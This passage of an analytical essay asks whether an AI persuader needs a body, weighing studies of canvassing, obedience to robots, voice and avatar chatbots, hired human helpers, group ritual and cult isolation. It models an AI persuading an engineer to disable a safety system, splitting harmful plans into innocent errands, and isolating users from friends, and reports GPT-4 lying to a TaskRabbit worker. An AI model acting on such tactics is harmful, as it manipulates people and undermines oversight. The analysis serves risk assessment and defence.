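Visits cost political campaigns more than telephone calls, so campaigns want to know whether visits work better. In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), Alan Gerber and Donald Green described an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven. Before the 1998 election, they randomly chose which households would get a visit, a telephone call or a letter urging them to vote. Visits raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Letters raised turnout slightly, and telephone calls made no detectable difference.

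This design deals with the problem that inflated the email ratio. Gerber and Green compared everyone they assigned to a visit, including those who never came to the door, with everyone they didn't, then adjusted for the share that canvassers reached. If canvassers reach a third of a group and turnout in the whole group rises by three points, the visits must have raised turnout by about nine points among those reached. Telephone calls still show no effect after the same adjustment, so unanswered calls can't explain the gap between visits and calls.

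The way the calls were made may explain part of the difference between calls and visits. In New Haven, staff at a commercial telephone bank made the calls, working quickly from a script. David Nickerson (2006) pooled eight experiments in which volunteers made the calls and found that turnout rose by nearly four percentage points among people they spoke to. That is less than half the effect of a visit in New Haven, though the elections and voters were different. Conversations at a distance seem to work better when the caller doesn't rush, and an AI system has no need to rush.

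Turnout is also a kind of compliance, since most people already think they ought to vote and the canvasser only has to get them to do it. Changing their choice of candidate is much harder, even in person. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Deep canvassing does change some attitudes, but ordinary visits mostly get people to act on views they already hold. Presence may therefore help a lot in getting people to do a small favour or obey an order, but much less in changing their minds.

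### Leaders who came to town

Researchers have run few randomised experiments on would-be dictators, but leaders who tour a country visit some towns and miss others. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) used this variation to measure the effect of Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933. Over five national elections, they compared how the Nazi vote changed in places where he had appeared with how it changed in similar places where he hadn't. The speeches had a negligible effect in every election except the presidential runoff of April 1932, where the effect was modest. That runoff followed a very short and one-sided campaign.

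This is surprising if one thinks of Hitler as the model of a leader who held crowds spellbound. The comparison shows that once a movement has newspapers and local branches, one more personal appearance wins few extra votes. It doesn't show that his oratory was unimportant, because people in towns he never visited could still read about him, hear from those who had seen him, and meet local party members he had inspired. The result counts against the claim that each follower has to have been in the leader's presence, but it doesn't settle whether Hitler could have built the movement without ever appearing in person.

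In *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, Lydia Assouad found a clearer effect from visits by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. His government promoted a new national identity, and one sign that families had accepted it was giving their children names in "pure Turkish", the reformed language. Parents in places he visited became more likely than parents elsewhere to choose such names. Visits by his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, had less effect, which suggests that it mattered who came. A child's name lasts a lifetime, so it is better evidence of commitment than a vote, though choosing one requires little sacrifice.

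Assouad's evidence suggests that Atatürk had his effect largely by winning over local elites, who carried on his work after he left. If so, his presence mattered most with a fairly small number of people. The hoax caller also worked through local helpers, but he recruited them by telephone, whereas Atatürk went in person. The two historical studies also measured different things at different stages. Hitler was seeking votes against competing parties, while Atatürk already ruled the state that his visits promoted. We can't tell from either case what the man could have done by letter.

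### What extra calls can make up for

A persuader who does worse with each person can compensate by trying more people. Suppose 100 people receive an order in person and 65 obey, the rate in Milgram's first experiment. If only 22.5% obey by telephone, it takes about 289 calls for 65 people to obey. (At the 20.5% that textbooks give, it takes about 317.) A human who spends half an hour on each call would need more than two working weeks for the extra 189 calls, while an AI system could make all 289 at once.

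Even the 34-fold gap is small by this standard. At the rates in Roghanizad and Bohns's first experiment, getting 65 completed questionnaires would take about 91 requests in person or about 3,100 by email, which is not many emails for a spammer. So if a harm needs *some* number of people to cooperate and it doesn't matter who they are, an AI's lack of a body means it has to ask more people, but doesn't prevent much.

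However, failed attempts can expose the campaign. The 100 meetings produce 35 people who refused, and the 289 calls produce 224, any of whom might warn others or report the attempt. The hoax caller could go on for years because McDonald's didn't pass the warnings on to its restaurants. An AI company or a police force that collected such reports would have over six times as many chances to notice the telephone campaign as the meetings, provided that people recognised what had happened to them.

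Extra calls are much less useful when the persuader needs one particular person, such as the engineer who can switch off a safety system. The engineer has a 65% chance of obeying in person and a 22.5% chance by telephone, and calling 288 other people doesn't change those odds. Calling the same engineer again might help. Five independent attempts by telephone would succeed about 72% of the time, slightly more often than one visit. Repeated calls to the same person wouldn't be independent, though, because someone who has refused once has already thought of reasons to refuse and is more likely to tell a colleague about the second call.

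The gap widens if several particular people all have to agree. Suppose an action requires three officials, each of whom decides alone. All three would obey about 27% of the time in person (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65), but about 1% of the time by telephone. The absent persuader's disadvantage grows from about threefold with one official to about 24-fold with three. Requiring several named people to approve a dangerous action is therefore a much better defence against a persuader who can't be in the room than against one who can, as long as those people don't all take advice from the same assistant and the persuader can't send someone to see them.

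## What a machine gains from a robot body, a voice or a human helper

Someone can take an AI persuader that works through text chat and run the same language model inside a robot, give it a voice and a face on a screen, or let it pay a person to go where it can't. If any of these restores most of the persuasive advantage a human gains by being in the room, the AI's lack of a body does little to protect people from its influence.

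### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots or animated characters on a screen. Robots were more persuasive and were viewed more positively when they were in the room with people. People also performed better with a robot beside them than with the same robot on video.

Li also separated physical presence from embodiment, which means having a physical form whether or not it is in the room. Some people saw a real robot over a video link, while others saw an animated character. People responded to the two in much the same way, whereas the real robot should have had more effect if embodiment mattered. A company that gives its chatbot an animated robot body on a phone screen should therefore expect little from it. To get the benefit Li found, the company would have to put a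 machine in the user's home.

Ten years later, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* They pooled studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt its social presence, or how engaged they were. A related meta-analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, covered 30 studies with 1,944 participants and found no significant effect on how much people trusted or accepted robots.

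The two conclusions don't strictly conflict, because Esterwood and colleagues didn't measure persuasion. A robot might seem no more human in person and still be harder to refuse. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found roughly this pattern, in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. Felnhofer and colleagues found the reverse for human identity, where believing that a person controlled a virtual figure changed people's ratings but not their behaviour.

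The null results are also only weak evidence that presence makes no difference. The estimate for social presence comes from nine studies with 376 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.41 to 0.16. A correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is larger than the 0.65 that Felnhofer found for believing in a human controller, so a large effect is still possible. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so presence may matter a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others.

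Li's survey has a different weakness. It recorded the direction of each result but didn't calculate an average effect, so it shows that physically present robots tend to be more persuasive, but not how much more.

### Taking orders from a robot

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) gave a humanoid robot the role of Milgram's experimenter. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 took the same orders from a professor, while the supposed victim sat in the next room. As in the 2024 study of distance, the session ended at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. In each group, 18 of the 20 pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two people who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot stopped at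 the eighth.

A sample of 20 is enough to show that obeying a robot isn't rare in this setting. If only half of all people would obey, the chance of 18 or more out of 20 doing so would be about one in 5,000. But 20 people per group are too few to show that robots and professors are equally effective, because the results are also compatible with a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The early stopping point makes a gap harder to find here too.

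The study also doesn't show that the robot's body made people more likely to obey, because no group took orders from a machine without a body. Perhaps 18 of 20 people would also have obeyed a voice from a loudspeaker. Participants also knew they were in a university laboratory, and may have been obeying the psychologists who put the robot there. An AI persuader that sent a robot to someone's door would not have a university's backing.

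Robots seem to do worse when the work is dull. In a later experiment by Konrad Maj and colleagues, described by SWPS University in Poland, participants changed file extensions one after another, supervised by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot. When someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on. The obedience rate was 63% with the robot and 75% with the person. People supervised by the robot changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by a person, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23.

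This gap is far too small for a study with 20 people per group to detect. Researchers would need about 230 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 63% and 75%. So the two experiments may not disagree, and people may generally obey robots a little less than they obey humans.

Other findings support that reading. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work on compliance. In one experiment it covers, by Cormier and colleagues, people given a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. In several studies, making robots look more human had no significant effect on compliance. Results on authority were mixed, and in one experiment people complied more with a robot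 that didn't act like an authority.

A robot that gets 63% obedience where a human gets 75% is obeyed more than four-fifths as often. In Milgram's original experiments, when the human experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in the room, obedience fell to about a third of its earlier rate. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a machine in the room might recover a good part of the obedience a human loses by being absent. For now, the practical obstacle is getting a robot into the same room as the person it is meant to persuade.

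### Giving a language model a voice or a face

Most robots in this research have followed scripts or had a hidden human operator, so they don't show what a language model could do with a body. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) found no earlier study that had specifically tested whether a robot run by a language model could change people's decisions. They connected GPT-4 Turbo to a Pepper robot and had 12 people divide money among charities, lessons among school subjects, and ingredients within a meal. Each time, the robot argued for whichever option the person had given the least.

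Participants responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but the robot took about three seconds to reply, couldn't be interrupted and didn't understand the local dialect. Twelve people are too few for any statistical conclusion, as Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge, and all of them met the robot in person. We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether the robot persuaded people better than the same model would have in a chat window.

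Screen avatars are easier to study. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, discuss it with a chatbot by typing, or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The avatars and the chatbot all had the same facts about packaging. Before and after, participants chose between ordinary and lower-packaging versions of four products. The table shows how each group differed from the no-conversation group, after adjustment for participants' starting scores and characteristics.

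| What participants talked to | Extra low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Change in environmental attitudes (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale, speaking | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg avatar, speaking | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson avatar, speaking | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Unnamed woman, speaking | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

All four avatars changed product choices more than the chatbot did. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, since neither had a famous name or an animal's story, and the gap between them was about 0.4 of a product. This is the clearest evidence so far that a richer channel can make a language model's words more persuasive. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the picture, because every avatar had both.

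The advantage was also limited to an easy choice between products that cost the same, and nobody bought anything. The unnamed woman changed attitudes no more than the chatbot did, and only the whale clearly changed them more than having no conversation. None of the avatars increased how much of a bonus payment people pledged to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information, or their support for climate policies. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues used only text to get real money from donors.

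The text chatbot's lack of effect is a little surprising, given how well text has worked elsewhere. It may be because Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had the chatbot write short messages and mostly hold back figures until asked. The AI systems that beat professional canvassers did so by writing long messages full of claims. A text chatbot that can't do this loses its main advantage over a speaking one.

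An AI can say less aloud than in text in the same amount of time. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and contained around 1,310 words. In Hackenburg's text experiments, the AI alone wrote about 1,760 words in 14 minutes. Both rates are roughly 130 words a minute, but the spoken total includes the person's words as well as the AI's. If information is what changes opinions, speech will persuade better than text only if the benefit of sounding human outweighs the loss of information.

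This could explain why the first large test of voice had such different results from the tests in text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race. Spoken conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human did, and recorded clips of the AI shifted them 78% as much as human recordings. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had almost disappeared. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its early voice may have been unappealing. But the AI also loses its advantage in the number of words it produces when both sides speak.

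More recent spoken systems clearly do persuade people. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment with 616 participants, a model told to hold that feminism hasn't gone far enough moved people almost a full point towards that view on a scale from 0 to 10. A model told to hold the opposite view moved people 0.38 points. Neither model was told to be persuasive. The experiment had no text version, so it can't show what the voice added. The researchers note that evidence comparing voice with text is still sparse.

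Two smaller comparisons suggest that a voice may not add much. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), spoken and typed conversations both moved people more than a control conversation did, but the spoken group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked. *Future You* (2025) let people converse with a simulation of their older selves by text, voice or avatar. All three made people feel more connected to their future selves, and the differences between them weren't significant, but feeling that connection isn't the same as accepting someone else's argument.

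Nobody has yet shown that a language model is better at changing political opinions with a voice or an on-screen face than with text. In Hackenburg's experiments, replacing a single written message with a conversation, which requires no body, made a much clearer difference.

### Paying or persuading people to act

A body helps a persuader by making its requests harder to refuse and by letting it do physical tasks, such as collecting a package or holding a door open. A hired stranger can easily do these tasks, but it is much less certain that the stranger can also supply the social pressure of a leader's presence.

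OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report describes an early case of an AI system getting a human to do something for it. Outside testers had GPT-4 try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to ask for help, while a researcher operated the website for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, which was enough to persuade the worker to solve the puzzle. The task was small and took place entirely online.

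By 2026 an AI system could hire people without hiding that it was a machine. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened that February, lets AI agents post jobs and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that within two weeks the company claimed 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. The paper compares RentAHuman to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs in bulk, except that RentAHuman's workers can act in the physical world. Attackers who needed an accomplice to act in person used to search dark-web forums, encrypted chats or their own contacts, which was slow and hard to automate.

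RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a shopfront or documenting an event. But registering takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone has found work. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the platform's success as symbolic so far. A photograph with the article shows a worker in Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job", which is closer to a publicity stunt than an errand. Still, the registrations suggest that many people don't object in principle to taking orders from software if it pays.

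Some people have acted for AI systems without payment. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, organised a gathering in a San Francisco park to celebrate a story they had written. A human volunteer hosted it, and about two dozen people came, compared with the agents' assigned target of 100. The guests presumably came because they found the idea amusing, so the event is weak evidence of what people would do for an AI system if it required some sacrifice.

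Allan Brooks, a recruiter who believed that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, wrote at the chatbot's urging to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. He warned them that his discovery threatened the encryption that protects the internet. The claim was false, and he risked his professional reputation by making it. There's no sign that ChatGPT was pursuing a goal of its own, but a system that had one could have used his willingness to act on its advice.

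These cases show that an AI persuader doesn't need a body to reach someone in person if one person nearby agrees to go on its behalf. The hoax caller needed only one manager, and an AI system can make far more attempts than he could. If one person in 1,000 would agree to some request, asking 3,000 people gives a 95% chance of finding at least one who agrees. By comparison, making a robot even slightly harder to refuse is an expensive engineering problem.

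As with telephone calls, every extra request gives someone another chance to report the persuader. But hardly anyone would report an innocent-sounding request, such as one to photograph a building, so the approach works best when the help doesn't look harmful.

### Where a human helper falls short

A persuader can overcome people's reluctance to help with a harmful plan by splitting it into innocent parts, so that one worker buys a component, another collects it and a third delivers it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that marketplaces will have to screen for combinations of steps that look benign individually. But a plan with more parts has more chances to fail. A plan that needs five errands to succeed, each with an 80% chance, works only about a third of the time.

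An AI persuader also has trouble knowing whether a helper has done the job. Some of Milgram's participants cheated when the experimenter was only on the telephone, and a worker who wants to be paid has an even stronger reason to lie. A photograph sent as proof may be old or AI-generated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists authenticating workers' evidence without intrusive surveillance among the unsolved problems of marketplaces for hiring such helpers. The persuader could hire a second person to check on the first, but it would then have the same trouble verifying the second person's report.

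Payment can expose the plan too. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow until the job is finished, so the company can refuse a suspicious job or freeze the payment. A persuader that wins someone over in conversation avoids this obstacle because nobody has to process a payment. The law may discourage helpers in either case, although it isn't yet clear who would be liable if an AI agent's instructions were illegal.

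Hired strangers are also little help in reaching one particular person, such as the engineer who can switch off a safety system. They can deliver a letter but probably can't get past reception, and the engineer has no reason to listen if they do. The right helper would be one of the engineer's colleagues or friends. But the machine would first have to persuade that person at a distance, though that is easier if any of 20 colleagues would do.

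Even a helper in the room may not influence people as a leader would. In Milgram's "teacher in charge" condition, many people obeyed a fellow participant, but a scientist had put him in charge. Someone who reads out an AI's arguments from a phone has no comparable authority, and may be nervous, unconvincing or easily talked out of helping.

A paid helper also has little reason to continue once the work becomes dangerous or the money runs out. Years of service require lasting commitment, not just the compliance needed for one errand. The leaders in the historical record rarely had to sustain that commitment by themselves, because their followers kept one another loyal.

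## Whether group rituals can be replaced

Followers keep one another loyal partly through group rituals, which many sociologists think create devotion as well as express it. If these sociologists are right, and if rituals work only among people in the same place, an AI persuader could win over thousands of individuals without ever forming them into a movement.

### What a gathering is supposed to do

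The French sociologist Émile Durkheim set out the classic theory in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He argued that when people assemble around the same object, they excite one another until they do things they would never do alone. He called this collective effervescence. One of his examples was the night of 4 August 1789, when France's revolutionary assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges. According to Durkheim, its members had refused such a sacrifice the day before and were surprised at themselves the day after. Because the feeling fades, churches and political parties have to keep meeting.

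Durkheim also thought that a crowd could attach this feeling to almost anything, and could treat an ordinary man as a kind of god even if he had done nothing to deserve it. Much of the book is about Australian clans that revered the emblem of an animal or plant. An emblem doesn't lead the ritual or take an active part in it, so on Durkheim's account a crowd could in principle revere a chatbot, though people would still have to gather to do so.

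In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), the American sociologist Randall Collins turned the theory into four conditions: people assemble in the same place, some barrier excludes outsiders, the participants focus on the same thing and know that they are doing so, and they share a mood. The focus and the mood then strengthen each other as people fall into a common rhythm. If the ritual works, they leave feeling like members of a group, more confident, and ready to defend its symbols.

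Only the first condition requires people to be physically together by definition, but Collins thought the shared focus and mood were hard to achieve otherwise. People in a room pick up one another's posture, expressions and breathing, and they time their speech to within tenths of a second. He doubted that email could build much solidarity. He expected large ceremonies to work better on a screen than small parties because viewers already know the symbols. He expected this only if viewers could see the congregation and sometimes met other believers.

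Collins (2020), in *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity*, argues that being together matters chiefly because it makes a shared focus and rhythm easier to achieve. Other ways of achieving them might therefore exist. In 2004 he had warned that devices able to imitate the signals people exchange in a crowd could be addictive and could give whoever controlled them great power over others.

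### Experiments on moving in time

Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath tested one part of the theory in three experiments, reported in *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009). People who had moved in time with each other cooperated more in economic games afterwards, even when this meant a personal sacrifice.

Wiltermuth then tested whether moving together would also make people more willing to do harm, in two studies described in Medical Xpress' *Is there a dark side to moving in sync?* (2012). In one, 155 people in teams of three moved plastic cups to music, some in time with their teammates and some not, while a control group just held their cups. The teams then chose what the next group would have to listen to. One option was 90 seconds of very loud static, and in about half the teams a planted member argued for it. People who had moved in time with their teammates were more likely to go along.

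In the other study, 89 people went for a walk with an experimenter and then had 30 seconds to funnel sow bugs into what they thought was an extermination device, though no bugs died. People who had walked in step with the experimenter who gave the order put in about 54% more bugs than people who had just walked alongside, and twice as many as people who had walked in step with a different experimenter.

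These figures imply that the total was about 54% higher for people who had walked in step with the person giving the order than for ordinary walkers, and about 23% lower for people who had walked in step with someone else. Each group had only about 22 people, so the drop may well be chance. But if walking in step really does increase obedience specifically to the person one walked with, an AI persuader that arranged a march would mostly build loyalty to whoever led it.

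The evidence that moving in time with others changes behaviour at all is weaker than these results suggest. *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) combined 60 experiments and found average effects of 0.49 standard deviations on attitudes such as liking and closeness, and 0.45 on behaviour such as helping and cooperating. But in many of the experiments, the experimenter knew which participants were supposed to bond and might have unintentionally treated them more warmly. In the nine behavioural experiments where the experimenter didn't know, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

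The table shows how Rennung and Göritz coded Wiltermuth's experiments on walking and cups, along with four by Adena Schachner and Samuel Mehr that they cite as failed replications of earlier work. (They count 156 people in the cup study.)

| Experiment | People | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Did the experimenter know the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltermuth, closeness after walking | 70 | 0.52 (−0.06 to 1.09) | No |
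| Wiltermuth, sow bugs | 89 | 0.62 (0.01 to 1.24) | Yes |
| Wiltermuth, cups and static | 156 | 0.66 (0.14 to 1.18) | Yes |
| Schachner and Mehr, sample 1 | 27 | −0.04 (−0.77 to 0.70) | No |
| Schachner and Mehr, sample 2 | 55 | −0.11 (−0.64 to 0.41) | No |
| Schachner and Mehr, sample 3 | 45 | 0.29 (−0.42 to 1.00) | No |
| Schachner and Mehr, sample 4 | 120 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.32) | No |

In both studies of harm, the experimenters knew the condition, and the interval for the sow bug result only just excludes zero. Most of the replications are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

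Participants' own expectations could also produce the results. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, described one of Wiltermuth and Heath's experiments to 216 people and asked them to predict how the walkers would feel. Their predictions closely matched the published results, including the lack of any effect on happiness, although they hadn't taken part in the walking. A published reply, *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, objects that imagining an activity can have some of the same effects as doing it, and cites studies of infants, who are unlikely to guess what an experimenter wants. Moving in time may well have a real effect on attitudes, since the review *Beyond unison* points out that this effect remained when experimenters didn't know which condition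 participants were in.

It may not matter much to a persuader whether a bond comes from singing together or from the belief that singing creates bonds. Worshippers arrive with expectations about what a service will do to them, and a leader benefits from the bond either way. An AI system could encourage the belief that singing creates bonds in text.

An AI persuader would have more trouble using rhythm to bond people to itself. In 2014, Jacques Launay, Roger Dean and Freya Bailes had people tap in time with sounds that supposedly came from a partner, whom they saw only on video. People liked the partner more if they had tapped with the sounds instead of between them, so the partner didn't have to be in the room. When participants thought a computer had made the sounds, tapping in time made no difference to liking. The two samples had only 33 and 41 people, but the result fits the threshold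 model, in which a known program has less social influence than a person.

### Painful rituals

*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas et al., 2013) studied fewer than 100 Hindus in Mauritius around the festival of Thaipusam. Some had just attended a collective prayer, and others had just taken part in the *kavadi*, a procession in which devotees pierce their skin with needles and skewers and carry heavy shrines to a hilltop temple. The researchers paid each person 200 rupees and gave them a private chance to donate some of it to the temple.

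People gave about 80 rupees after the prayer and about 130 after piercing themselves. Those who walked in the procession without being pierced gave the most, about 160 rupees. People who reported feeling more pain, or perceiving more of it in others, also tended to give more.

This study is better evidence that ritual affects behaviour than the laboratory studies are, because the ceremony and the money were real. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to have their cheeks pierced, and people who choose to join such a procession may be more generous to the temple anyway. The companions' donations suggest that a follower doesn't need to suffer personally to be affected, though the companions had spent hours beside people who were suffering. The study therefore can't show whether watching on a phone would have had the same effect.

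Physical presence alone isn't enough either. Ivana Konvalinka and colleagues (2011) found that at a fire-walk in a Spanish village, the walkers' heart rates rose and fell together with those of watching friends and relatives, but not with those of unrelated visitors in the same crowd. People's existing relationships seem to have mattered more than how close they were standing.

### The same event in person and on a screen

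The best test of whether a ritual requires physical presence would randomly assign people to attend in person or online, then measure their commitment months later. The pandemic forced millions of people online, but not at random, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Collins collected observations, interviews and news reports during the first months. He concluded that online gatherings produced a weaker form of solidarity, and that people found it easier to maintain relationships online than to start them. He also recalled an earlier board meeting of a professional association, which a snowstorm had turned into a two-day conference call. When someone announced that the association had won a large grant, nobody reacted. Of the 20 people he later polled, 18 disliked the call.

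*Being in a crowd bonds people via physiological synchrony* (2022), by Gabriela Baranowski-Pinto and colleagues, offers a more controlled comparison. The study measured the heart rates of college basketball fans who watched games either at the stadium or on television. The stadium fans' heart rates were more in sync, and greater synchrony was associated with a more powerful experience and a stronger bond with other fans. However, watching a basketball game differs from undergoing a conversion, and the home viewers had no way to make themselves heard.

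Technology can partly replace gathering in person. When political tensions kept fans out of a Tunisian football match in 2013, an app let them tap their phones to make recorded cheering louder over the stadium's loudspeakers. Collins reports that enthusiasm was high, and thinks the app worked because each fan could hear how their own tapping added to the noise. Being online at the same time probably isn't enough. In *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments* (2021), 1,238 people played a cooperation game, and interacting live made no significant difference to how much they cooperated.

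Churches provide the largest comparison. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of Americans who regularly attended services in person felt a strong connection to the other people there. Fewer than a third of those who watched services online or on television felt strongly connected to the people attending in person. Some of that gap must come from differences between the people who choose to stay at home and those who attend.

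Collins predicted that religious belief would fall drastically if people couldn't gather for one to two years, and said that church attendance after the epidemic would test this. According to Pew, the share of American adults who attended services at least monthly fell slightly, from 33% in 2019 to 30% in 2022. This wasn't a fair test, because many congregations were meeting again within a year and had streamed their services in the meantime. Still, established believers seem able to go without full gatherings for months and mostly come back.

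Whether people can *become* devoted without gatherings is a separate question. Collins cites research that conversions happen mainly at big evangelical meetings, and that many converts stop participating within a year, once they return to smaller, routine services. So a crowd may be good at getting people to make a decision, even if sustaining it depends mostly on something else.

### Groups formed around chatbots

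An AI system can write a ceremony and direct the people who hold it. In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, that ChatGPT had largely written and that avatars led from a screen. The Associated Press reported that some people filmed it enthusiastically, while others wouldn't say the Lord's Prayer aloud. The congregation was focused on the same thing but apparently didn't share a mood. Most people had presumably come out of curiosity.

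People can also talk to a chatbot privately and then find one another. The Reddit community for people with AI partners had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it in 2025. That is many times the number who ever followed Applewhite and Nettles, but joining takes one click, and the membership was about one person for every 30,000 weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern among Reddit users whose chatbots had taken on mystical personalities, often preoccupied with spirals and awakening. Some chatbots encouraged their users to set up forums and websites, and users shared prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. This resembles a movement that recruits through private conversations and has no human leader. But Lopez searched for striking examples, and chatbots wrote many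 of the posts, so the number of accounts is weak evidence of how many people really believed.

Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o got OpenAI to restore it to paying users within days of withdrawing it in August 2025, at least for a few months. Most of them had never met and had formed their attachment to the model alone, but they acted as a group. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and argued that taking away people's choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest.

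There is no good evidence that any AI system planned these groups. The groups asked little of their members, who mostly wrote posts. Heaven's Gate was much smaller, but its core members lived together for two decades.

People harmed by chatbots also find one another. Allan Brooks, who had believed in ChatGPT's mathematical breakthrough, went on to help run the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences. If an AI persuader lets its users meet, they can compare what it has told them, and they may notice if it has told a thousand people that each of them is uniquely chosen.

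### Private conversation as a substitute for the group

A persuader might therefore do better by keeping its followers apart, since a single ally can help someone resist. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, when everyone else in a group gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, people went along with it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, people went along with the wrong one only about a quarter as often. Most of Milgram's participants likewise stopped obeying after two fellow teachers refused.

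Suppose someone has ten friends, each with a one-in-ten chance of talking them out of a dangerous belief. If the friends' efforts are independent, there is about a 35% chance that all ten fail. If a chatbot persuades the person to tell nobody, the chance that the belief persists rises to 100%, even though the chatbot's own arguments are no better. The accountant Eugene Torres cut back on contact with his friends and family on ChatGPT's advice, and Brooks gave up his false belief only after he consulted a second chatbot.

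Research on cults suggests that removing a recruit's outside friends contributes to conversion but isn't enough on its own. For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small religious group in California that later became known as the Unification Church. They distinguished "verbal converts", who professed the belief, from "total converts", who also acted on it. People became verbal converts if they formed a close bond with a member and had few or no outside relationships strong enough to hold them back. To become total converts, they also needed intensive daily contact with other members.

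Lofland and Stark studied one small group and reasoned largely from the people who joined it, so their account is a hypothesis about conversion in general. If they are right, a chatbot could produce verbal converts by befriending people who are already lonely. It could produce total converts only if talking to it every day can replace daily contact with other believers.

A chatbot could perhaps replace group ritual, at least in part. Collins counts a conversation between two people as a small ritual. A private chat keeps outsiders out and has a shared focus, and a flattering chatbot will readily match the user's mood. Text lacks the split-second rhythm of speech, though a voice system might supply some of it. If devotion fades without renewal, a chatbot can renew it several times a day, rather than once a week as a church usually does.

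Each user would bond separately with the chatbot, though, not with other users. That could be enough for a persuader that only needs one engineer to copy a file. It would be a poor way to build an organisation, because members have to trust one another and keep going when the chatbot is unavailable. Isolated followers also recruit nobody, which is a serious loss because new religions have tended to spread through friends and relatives. An AI persuader can make up for some of that by approaching those people itself, if they use the same system.

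An AI persuader also has to rely on users to keep away from anyone who might object, and they can change their minds if a relative calls. Jim Jones, by contrast, housed his followers in a remote settlement in the Guyanese jungle and had armed guards to keep them there.

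## Whether influence depended on physical force

Jones's guards illustrate a general problem with using human cases to judge AI persuaders. If leaders like him got their way by force, their followers' deaths are weak evidence of what anyone could achieve by talking, and an AI persuader would lack the means that mattered most. Whether this is right depends on how leaders used force. A leader can use it to recruit people, to stop them from leaving, or to attack others through followers who obey orders.

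### Recruiting, confining and attacking

Cult leaders seldom use force to recruit people, though it can work. In February 1974, the Symbionese Liberation Army, an American revolutionary group, kidnapped Patty Hearst, a 19-year-old newspaper heiress. Two months later she took part in a bank robbery with her captors. People still argue over whether she had converted or was only trying to stay alive. The jury that convicted her in 1976 rejected her defense that she had acted under duress.

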